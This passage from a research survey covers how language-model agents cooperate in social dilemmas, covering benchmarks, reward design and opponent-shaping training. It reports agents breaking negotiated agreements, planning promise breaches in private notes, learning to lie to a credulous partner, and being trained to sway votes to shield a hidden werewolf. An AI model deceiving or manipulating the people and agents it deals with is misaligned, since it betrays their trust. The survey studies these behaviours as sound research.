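With two players, retaliation always falls on the player who provoked it, but in a larger group it can also hurt players who did nothing wrong. Duque and colleagues trained small neural networks on a game in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent that picks more to punish one greedy neighbour leaves fewer apples for everyone. The crawlers that overloaded SourceHut were probably in a similar position, since a crawler that slowed down or sped up would have affected all the others.

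Adding players does not always make a game more of a social dilemma. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), for example, one trained seller divides a limited number of messages among several buyers, so its main task is to find the best buyer for each item.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) moves furthest from a single fixed game. It changes the layout and hidden rules of its social dilemmas between versions, and agents have to discover both while they play. It describes each version with two curves instead of a payoff table. The curves show what an agent can expect from cooperating and from defecting as more of the others cooperate. Memorised strategies are of little use here, but failures are harder to interpret, because an agent may do badly because it misunderstood the rules rather than because it trusted the wrong partner.

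## Measuring how the model plays before training

Researchers need to measure how a model plays before training it on games like these. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a cooperative agent learned to cooperate in training or already did. All the small open models that Piche and colleagues trained began above the greedy payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but the Llama and Gemma models began with low scores in the two dividing games. A model may score low because it misunderstood the rules rather than because it was greedy.

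### The CoopEval experiments

Tewolde and colleagues compared six unmodified models for their benchmark, CoopEval: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point it puts in.
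- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Undercutting the other player by one always pays, until both name 2.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

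Each model was instructed to maximise its own points and was not given the games' names. The model gave a probability for each action, and a program drew an action from those probabilities, because language models are poor at choosing randomly. In most conditions, every combination of models played each game three times. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

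The models first played single rounds, where a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. They then played with added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. With repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved, and how those players' own partners behaved.

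A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It follows a plan that everyone can read. A good plan is to cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise to defect for those who delegated. A player who refuses to delegate then gains nothing, because the mediator never cooperates with that player.

A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. Suppose a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay a cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

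The table shows the average payoffs on the scale from 0 to 1:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
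| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In single rounds, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated much. It did so about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Repeating the games increased cooperation a lot, but far more in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game than in the other two. A researcher who measured only the repeated prisoner's dilemma would therefore overestimate how much these models cooperate in general.

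Cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, so the differences between mechanisms come from how the models handled them. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so a model may have scored low because it expected the others to defect, not because it reasoned badly.

Contracts did best, but they depend on a program that makes the payments automatically, and training an agent cannot supply that enforcement. Some of the group averages also combine unequal scores. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 everyone gets from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between repetitions, but because scores can be this unequal, a high group average is weak evidence that each agent can protect itself.

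### First moves and changing partners

GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, even when they would keep the same partners. Defecting early can lower their payoffs against a partner that reciprocates, because a single defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns retaliating against each other.

Opening moves were worse when partners changed, with every model except the Gemini ones defecting in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in those same two games. In later rounds, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. They did little to reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. But partners lack a record only in the first round, so part of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation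 over the game.

Reciprocity is harder with changing partners because punishing a defector adds a defection to the punisher's own record. The next partner may mistake it for greed and defect too, so one greedy player can spread defection through a group. Although a fuller record shows whether an earlier defection was a punishment, the models did worse with it, possibly because they handle long histories badly.

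An agent that cooperates well with one fixed partner may do badly in a market where it meets a stranger each time. Piche and colleagues train their agents in games with a single partner, so their results apply mainly to lasting relationships.

### Earlier models

Earlier models had different weaknesses. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play two-player games with one another, with scripted strategies and with people. In the 2023 preprint, they report that GPT-4 always defected after the other player had defected once. It also failed to learn the simple convention of taking turns in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. Giving it information about the other player, or asking it to predict the other's move before choosing its own, changed how it played.

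Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), found almost the opposite problem in other models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more. Those two also rarely retaliated against opponents that defected only occasionally.

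The newer models in CoopEval change their play between a single round and a repeated game much more than the models in older studies did. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their moves, the most common were the model's own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. Concern for the group hardly appeared in single rounds. The older studies used different prompts and opponents, so exact comparisons are unreliable, but recent models seem to cooperate less out of habit and more because the game rewards it.

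It is less clear that models respond to finer changes in incentives. Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 and found no consistent effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that earlier experiments also found models largely unresponsive to this probability, although it strongly affects human cooperation. But with CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile at any probability above one half. A sensible player therefore has no reason to play differently at 0.7 and 0.9, so a real test needs values on both sides of one half.

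### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 in which six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost their remaining units with a known probability p.

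If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If they contribute nothing, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. The group should therefore contribute nothing if p is below one half and meet the target if p is above one half. Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five providers: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model first played against copies of itself.

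Every model except Grok contributed roughly 20 units at every positive risk, and Grok usually contributed far more. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when the money could not help anyone. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk but its usual share at a risk of 10 per cent. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the better strategy at each risk level, yet their play hardly changed with the risk.

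The original prompt did not give players a goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. With this wording, only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions differed clearly between low and high risk, rising from 7.7 units at 10 per cent to 20.1 at 90 per cent. Some apparent generosity may therefore come from an unclear goal.

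The models reacted to their partners, but often badly. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players for 1,000 games. The models played optimally in only 186 of them, all of them cases where the best play happened to be an equal share. With partners who never contributed, the best response was to give nothing, but Qwen and Grok still contributed 11 to 12 units per game after the target had become impossible to reach.

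Six copies of Gemini playing together always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round and the Gemini players had left no margin for a missed contribution.

Measured cooperation rates also depend on how researchers define cooperation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a public goods game with groups of five copies of one model. Each player had 20 tokens per round and got back 0.32 tokens for each one it put in the pool. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. By this measure, cooperation rates ranged from zero for Qwen Plus to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude contributed only half its tokens on average.

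The results also varied between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 55.5 per cent in what appears to be the same condition in the next. Each setup had only five trials of 20 rounds, so small differences between models in such a study may be due to chance.

### Promises, contracts and messages

CoopEval's contracts changed the payoffs automatically, but most agreements between agents will depend at least partly on the agents keeping them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) tested agreements of this kind. One agent plays a customer and the other a caterer. They negotiate a contract in ordinary language, which nothing forces them to keep, and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production, during which prices change and some food spoils or gets lost.

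Sajja and colleagues compare the models with three computed strategies. One always keeps the contract, another exploits a partner that does so, and the third complies until it sees a breach and then protects itself. The language models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of games, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling the models not to break agreements, or describing penalties for doing so, cut the rate to 2.8–13.1 per cent, but the models also earned considerably less.

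Negotiation often failed when conditions were uncertain. In one highly unpredictable version, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. An agent may therefore do badly because it signed a poor contract or because its partner broke a good one.

*When Agents Lie*, published in July, looks separately at what agents plan, say and do. In each of ten rounds, five agents write a private plan, announce a move in turn and then choose their actual move. Where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word most often, they had written over 90 per cent of those breaches into their private plans beforehand. These agents did not simply change their minds at the last moment, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

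Agents could break their promises without being greedy. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both acted against more than 96 per cent of their announcements. The GPT agents nearly always ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 points each. If the test had recorded only honesty, both groups would have scored equally badly.

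Some models also changed quickly with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game but only 6 per cent in the second. In a game where somebody has to volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 per cent to more than 30. A single average over ten rounds would hide both changes.

Messages can help cooperation recover after mistakes. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which one move in ten flipped by accident. Some agents received neutral instructions, some had to be benevolent, and some had to deceive. After a round of mutual defection, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them, because a player could explain an accident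 or announce that it would cooperate next.

The deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Partners could punish a deceiver by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but they could not exclude one player from the benefits in a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource. In that game, a deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without them. The deceivers were instructed to lie, so these results show how much damage a liar can do but don't measure how often an unmodified model would choose to lie.

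Seyedin and colleagues found that public messages raised average cooperation from 59 to 92 per cent, while private messages raised it only to 70 per cent.

### Prompting the model to play tit-for-tat

If a model does not reciprocate, the easiest remedy is to prompt it to. Piche and colleagues wrote a tit-for-tat prompt for each of their three games and tested an untrained model with them. The prisoner's dilemma prompt states the rule in terms of the moves A and B. With this prompt, the model played much like tit-for-tat, so reciprocity alone does not require training in this game.

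The same approach did not produce robust cooperation in Split No-Comm or Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, the prompt defines cooperating as asking for all of an item that the player values more, none of an item that the partner values more, and half of an item that they value equally. Defecting means asking for everything. In Trust-and-Split, cooperating also means telling the truth about one's hand, and defecting means lying about it and asking for all ten coins.

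These rules are much harder to follow than copying a letter. The model has to use the values in the last round to judge whether the partner's proposal was cooperative, then work out its own proposal from new values. In Trust-and-Split it must also check the partner's message against the hand revealed afterwards.

The rule for Trust-and-Split also can't always detect grabbing, because a player with the winning hand asks for all ten coins whether it is sharing or grabbing. A partner that always grabs but tells the truth therefore looks cooperative in about half the rounds, and a tit-for-tat player shares with it in the round after each of those. If the hands in each round are independent, the grabber averages about 40 points a round and the tit-for-tat player about 26. Sharing would have earned the grabber 50, so the rule still rewards cooperation. The model probably failed more because it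 followed the rule poorly than because of the rule itself, and a stronger model might do better with the same prompt.

Another option is to have a model write a complete strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. Strategies from neutral or cooperative prompts usually resembled tit-for-tat and, with the basic prompt, cooperated with one another in almost every round. But GPT-4o's neutral strategies averaged only 1.55 points a round against its own aggressive ones, which averaged 2.26. A developer can inspect such a program before using it, but a fixed program is harder to write for a game with free conversation.

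### What to record

The most useful record is how often the model cooperates after each possible result of the previous round. A model that cooperates half the time against an opponent that moves at random could be playing tit-for-tat or choosing at random itself. Only the separate rates distinguish the two, because tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move, while a random player cooperates half the time after either move. The first and last rounds need separate figures because the model has no earlier move to respond to in the first round, and its move in the last can't affect later play.

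Self-play scores alone cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player, because each earns 3 points a round against a copy of itself. The model therefore also needs to play scripted opponents. Affonso used 13, including always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Other scripts test particular weaknesses. One defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, which shows whether the model can recover from a bad start. Another forgives one defection in ten, which shows whether the model takes advantage of leniency. Scripted opponents do not show how the model would fare against an opponent that learns. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost to an agent trained against it.

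For each opponent, researchers should report both players' points and the best score the model could have achieved. They should also vary the incentives and include cases where cooperating cannot help anyone, as Huynh and colleagues did. If the agents talk, researchers should record their promises separately from their moves. They should count invalid answers separately too, so that a model that struggles with the answer format is not mistaken for a greedy one.

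Comparing the untrained model with the trained agent is fair only if both get the same prompts and opponents and play enough games to separate a real difference from luck. Piche and colleagues use 256 games for each pairing of trained agents. Their tit-for-tat prompts also belong in the baseline, because training isn't justified if the trained agent does no better than a prompted one.

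## Choosing the reward

Prompting did not produce robust reciprocity in the two dividing games, so an agent for such games has to learn it. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded moves more likely, so much of what the agent learns depends on what the designer rewards. The designer could reward the agent's own points, both players' combined points, or a score that also depends on a moral rule.

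### Each agent's own payoff

A short calculation shows why agents tend to become greedy when each is rewarded for the points it earns. That reward is the obvious choice because the points are what an agent's owner wants.

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects. Defections therefore tend to get positive advantages, and each update makes them more likely.

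Only the partner's reaction can outweigh this gain. Suppose both players normally cooperate, the partner responds only to the last move, and a defection lowers the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by r. The defector gains 2 points now and loses an expected 3r points in the next round, worth 2.7r at a discount factor of 0.9. Cooperating is better only if r exceeds 0.74. Tit-for-tat meets this condition with an r of 1, but a model that retaliates only half the time has an r of about 0.5 and falls short.

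In self-play the partner is a copy of the same model, so every update makes the partner more likely to defect too. If the copies react only weakly to each other, defecting always earns more than cooperating, though the gain shrinks from 2 points towards 1 as cooperation disappears. Once both copies nearly always defect, a cooperative move usually earns 0 instead of 1, and the model has almost no chance to learn what a long run of cooperation would earn.

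Piche and colleagues tested this by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of four to eight billion parameters with multi-agent GRPO. In all three games, every model's average score settled at the level of two greedy players, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above this level and drifted down to it. In the dividing games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, while the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level and then collapsed to it.

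The Qwen models' scores may have risen early and then fallen because the models learned to be greedy with the winning hand before the losing one, although the pattern looks like cooperation that training later destroyed. Under the rule for dividing coins in Trust-and-Split, two players who each ask for five coins average 27.5 points. If one asks for ten instead, that player gets 6.67 coins. The extra coins are worth 16.7 points to a player with the winning hand but only 1.7 to a player with the losing hand. Because larger advantages change the weights more, the model should first learn to ask for everything when it has the winning hand. The average score then rises to 35, since more coins go to the player who values them more. When the model later learns to ask for everything with a losing hand as well, the average falls back to 27.5.

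In the dividing games, a greedy player gains little, while its partner loses about half its points. But the agent's advantage is calculated only from its own points, so the partner's loss does not directly affect the update.

The trained agents in Trust-and-Split told each other their hands truthfully and then both claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner would claim every coin anyway. A test that only counted lies would have given these agents a perfect score. Their honesty depended on the partner. When Piche and colleagues trained agents against a fixed model that treated their messages as true, some learned to lie.

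More varied partners did not solve the problem. Piche and colleagues also had agents sometimes play older copies of themselves, still rewarded only for their own points, and the agents ended up playing greedily in all three runs of each game. However, all the trained models were small. A stronger model that already retaliated reliably might keep cooperating under the same reward, because its copies would retaliate and make defection unprofitable.

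### The sum of both payoffs

If the trouble is that the agent ignores its partner's losses, the simplest remedy is to reward it for the total that both players earn. The table shows how this changes the prisoner's dilemma:

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Reward for own points | Reward for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| **Defect** | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| **Cooperate** | Defect | 0 | 5 |
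| **Defect** | Defect | 1 | 2 |

An agent now earns more by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Piche and colleagues trained agents this way in Trust-and-Split, and two of them playing together averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50 points a round.

Against greedy agents, the same cooperators averaged only 17.5 points, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. The cooperators would have done better by being greedy themselves, since two greedy agents get 27.5 each. They scored below the 25 points that an honest sharer should get against a grabber, so they probably also misjudged some of their requests. The greedy agents earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, while their partners earned 32.4 less.

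The last two rows of the table show why these agents did not learn to defend themselves. Defecting is the only protection against a defector, but it earns a reward of 2, while cooperating earns 5. Each agent's training partner was also working for the total, so the agents never met a persistently greedy partner. Adding greedy partners would not be enough, because retaliating can lower the total. When a grabber meets a sharer in Trust-and-Split, the total averages 77.5, but it drops to 55 if the sharer starts grabbing too. An agent rewarded for the total would learn to retaliate only against partners who soon became more cooperative as a result.

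A shared reward makes more sense for agents that have the same owner and goal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent in a team on a single collective reward, without working out each agent's contribution, and lets the agents learn their own roles. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that even in teams, a shared reward hides individual contributions and can encourage free-riding. It instead compares the team's result with an estimate of the result without a given agent. This often improved how well pairs of models solved mathematics problems, though not for every model. Neither approach protects an agent from outsiders who do not share its goal.

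### Moral rules in the reward

A moral rule can be more selective than a sum. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, compared four rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with two billion parameters, and showed it only the previous round. The rule they used was that an agent should not defect against a player who has just cooperated. The table gives the results of training against tit-for-tat, over five random seeds:

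| Reward | What the agent receives each round | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | Its payoff | To defect |
| **Rule** | −3 for breaking the rule, otherwise 0 | To cooperate, almost never breaking the rule |
| **Total** | Both players' payoffs | To cooperate |
| **Own points and rule** | Its payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To cooperate about half the time, rarely breaking the rule |

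The first result is odd because tit-for-tat punishes defection. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best response to it once the discount factor exceeds one third. Defecting is best only for a player who gives little weight to later rounds, though Tennant and colleagues call the outcome a classic equilibrium. They define every reward for a single round, so training may not have rewarded the model for planning ahead.

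Combining the agent's own points with the rule avoids this problem. After the partner has cooperated, the 3-point penalty means that defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 if the partner cooperates again and 1 − 3 = −2 if the partner defects, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, respectively. After the partner has defected, the penalty does not apply, and defecting earns one point more than cooperating. Even an agent that ignores the future should therefore play tit-for-tat. The trained agents' play fits this, since each training episode started from a random previous round, and two tit-for-tat players who start from random moves cooperate half the time on average.

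Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents that had trained against tit-for-tat in four other games with two moves per player, using new labels for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The agents trained on the rule alone still followed it well, almost never defecting against a player who had just cooperated. They mostly defected after a defection. The agents trained on the total almost always cooperated, whatever the opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. In one game, each player gets 4 points if both "defect" and 1 if both "cooperate", so these agents were reducing the total that their training had rewarded. They had learned to cooperate, which always produced the highest total in the training game, rather than to work out which move would do so in other games.

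Some of the transfer may have come from a habit of choosing by label. Cooperation was "action1" in training and "action3" in the tests, so it always had the lower number. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the agents' behaviour changed. The agents also tended to show the same pattern of choices when a prompt used the training labels but contained no payoffs.

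In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues rewarded the model for its own points during the first half of training, then switched to a moral reward for the second half. By the end, it played much like the models trained only on that moral reward, so selfish play learned this way seems to be reversible.

The rule is a better basis for the reward than the total when an agent has to protect itself, because the rule allows retaliation. It is also easier to apply, since the designer needs to know only the partner's last move, not the partner's payoff. But the designer has to define what counts as cooperating, which is easy in the prisoner's dilemma and harder in Trust-and-Split, where grabbing can look like sharing.

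### Moral examples instead of rewards

A designer can also show the model how a moral player would reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers instead of searching for high rewards. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples of self-interested reasoning and another on 400 examples of moral reasoning. All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example had different payoffs and showed the calculation step by step.

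The self-interested player maximises its own expected points. The moral player maximises

½ × (own expected points, given how people usually play) + ½ × (own expected points if the other player used the same strategy).

The second half is a version of Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The table shows how often each player cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs:

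| | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People in an earlier study** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o before fine-tuning** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Self-interested version** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Moral version** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o already reciprocated in this game, but its choices barely changed with the payoffs. The moral version returned cooperation every time under five of the six sets of payoffs, but only 32 per cent of the time when the payoffs were 90, 45, 15 and 10. This fits the formula, because two players who always return cooperation get 45 points each under that set. They average 50 if whoever moves second always defects, since each is equally likely to move first. When Lu and colleagues described the two kinds of preference in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates and did not adjust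 consistently to the payoffs.

The self-interested version mistakenly cooperated every time it moved first. Given the payoffs above and its own stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating had an expected value of 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues think this happened because cooperating first was correct in many of the training examples. Like the agents that Tennant and colleagues trained on the total, the model seems to have learned the most common answer along with the reasoning behind it.

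Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices as two competing sellers. Cooperation between sellers is collusion, which makes buyers pay more. When the prompt hinted at collusion, unmodified GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least of the three. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version charged well below the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price. This benefits buyers but reduces profit for the agent's owner.

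These examples do not teach an agent to protect itself over many rounds, because each game ends after two moves. The moral version cooperates in 98 per cent of games when it moves first, and the self-interested version never cooperates in return. If the two played each other, the moral version would lose nearly every game in which it moved first.

### When winning is too vague a reward

All of these experiments reward or demonstrate individual moves in small games. In longer games with conversation, the agent may not be able to learn from the final result alone what it did right. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players have secret roles, talk in public and vote on whom to trust. Two hidden teams compete, so these are not social dilemmas, but training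 an agent to play them involves the same choice of what to reward.

Training was unstable when the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. A player who argues well can still lose because of a teammate's mistake, and then gets the same reward as a player who argued badly and lost. The exception was agents trained only as the Assassin in Avalon, which improved steadily with this reward. This supports the explanation, because the Assassin can win by correctly naming one hidden opponent at the end.

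Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding narrower skills. Rewarding correct guesses about other players' hidden teams in Avalon raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 55 to 78 per cent. Rewarding messages that moved other players' votes in the intended direction made all five tested models more persuasive, though some only slightly. They then combined the two rewards and trained all the players on one side together. In nine-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95, and against nine other models it won between 72 and 96 per cent of games. The win rate is not a fully separate test, because the combined reward also included intermediate events such as voting out an opponent, which is much of what winning requires.

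This method is risky for agents that deal with other people's agents. In one experiment, the persuasive agent had to protect a werewolf by turning the vote against another player. Two of the five models improved substantially at this, and the other three improved much less. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for persuasion may become more influential without becoming more truthful, and that rewarding agreement may just produce conformity. In a negotiation, rewarding an agent for getting its partner to cooperate could teach it to talk partners into bad deals.

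### Whether cooperative training survives incentives

Tewolde and colleagues object to prosocial training in general because it works only if users or developers choose it, and those who want an advantage over others may not. They also cite evidence that training models to reason has made them less cooperative, and older results in which agents learning independently in single-round dilemmas ended up defecting. They therefore prefer to change the game, with mechanisms such as repetition and contracts, so that even selfish agents have a reason to cooperate.

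Current models vary a lot in how far they give way to incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between earning 0.35 points for an easy task and paying a fee to find a hazard that threatened another agent. Finding the hazard earned the team one point, and the model received a known share of that point. The model therefore earned more by helping only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee.

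GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of the cases where helping lost it points, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 per cent, although both had correctly identified which choice earned more points. Fable 5 was much less generous in a fuller version of the game, in which the other agent also chose freely. There it looked for the hazard in 56 per cent of cases when looking was free and in 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. Some models can remain willing to help at a loss, but a developer cannot count on a model that does so in one setting to do so in another.

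The best reply to Tewolde and colleagues is that reciprocity doesn't require such willingness. In Trust-and-Split, an owner who cares only about points should still prefer a reciprocator, which earns close to 50 a round with other reciprocators, to a greedy agent, which earns 27.5 with other greedy agents. Simulations by Tewolde and colleagues support this. When they simulated populations in which better-scoring models became more common, cooperation increased under the mechanisms they tested, which include repetition.

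In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat can outscore constant defection even when few other players reciprocate. It scores 16 points more when the partner plays tit-for-tat (30 against 14) and 1 point less when the partner always defects (9 against 10). If these are the only two kinds of partner, tit-for-tat scores more on average as long as at least one partner in 16 reciprocates. This assumes that the same players meet for all ten rounds, since defection always scores more in a single round.

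Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 50 points and tit-for-tat earns 30. This 20-point advantage is larger than the advantage tit-for-tat has over constant defection against a reciprocating partner. Training agents on the total payoff therefore exposes them to exploitation and makes constant defection more profitable for everyone else.

An agent may not learn to reciprocate even when reciprocity is in its interest. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained with multi-agent GRPO were also maximising their own points, yet they earned about half of what they could have earned by sharing. Cooperation therefore conflicts less with self-interest in repeated games than it first appears, but an owner who wants a reciprocating agent needs a training signal that accounts for how the partner will respond.

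## Training for reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping provides a training signal of this kind. It assumes that the other player is also learning, and that what it learns depends partly on how the agent treats it. Piche and colleagues use an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps the ordinary policy gradient and changes only the number that scores each action. Training therefore takes no longer than usual. Earlier opponent-shaping methods needed much more computation.

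### Anticipating the other player's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method known as LOLA. Let θ stand for the agent's weights, φ for the other player's weights and V(θ, φ) for the agent's expected return. An ordinary learner changes θ to increase V(θ, φ). A LOLA agent changes θ to increase

V(θ, φ + Δφ),

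where Δφ is the update that the other player is about to make to improve its own score. That update depends on θ, because what the other player learns depends on how the agent plays. The agent therefore also gets credit for pushing the other player's next update in a helpful direction.

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point a round when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up losing an average of 1.98 points a round, while pairs of LOLA agents lost 1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent trained with an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 points a round and the learner lost 1.54, so both did worse than agents in the LOLA pairs.

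LOLA has to compute how changing each of the agent's weights would alter the update to each of the other player's weights. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

LOLA also needs the other player's weights, or an estimate of them based on that player's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues tried both in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. With the true weights, about 80 per cent of the coins that agents picked up were their own colour. With estimated weights, about 60 per cent were, not much more than if the agents had picked up every coin regardless of colour.

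Later methods removed some of these problems. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, whose results depend less on how a network encodes its strategy. POLA still simulates the other player's updates, however. Another successor, M-FOS, treats the whole training process as a larger game in which each move is a new strategy, and it needs no explicit model of the other player. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS's developers did not expect such complex strategies to emerge from such a general method. ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues used on small language models, belongs to the same family of methods as M-FOS.

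Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoided simulating updates altogether. They assume that the other player usually picks the actions that are worth the most to it, so the agent can influence the other player by changing what those actions are worth. Suppose both players start by moving at random, and the agent begins to defect after the other player's defections. Defecting is now worth less to the other player, which learns to do it less often. On a small Coin Game grid, LOQA agents needed 2 hours of training on one GPU, compared with 8 for POLA. All the LOQA runs met the researchers' strictest standard on grids up to six by six, while POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than three by three.

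### Deriving the training credit

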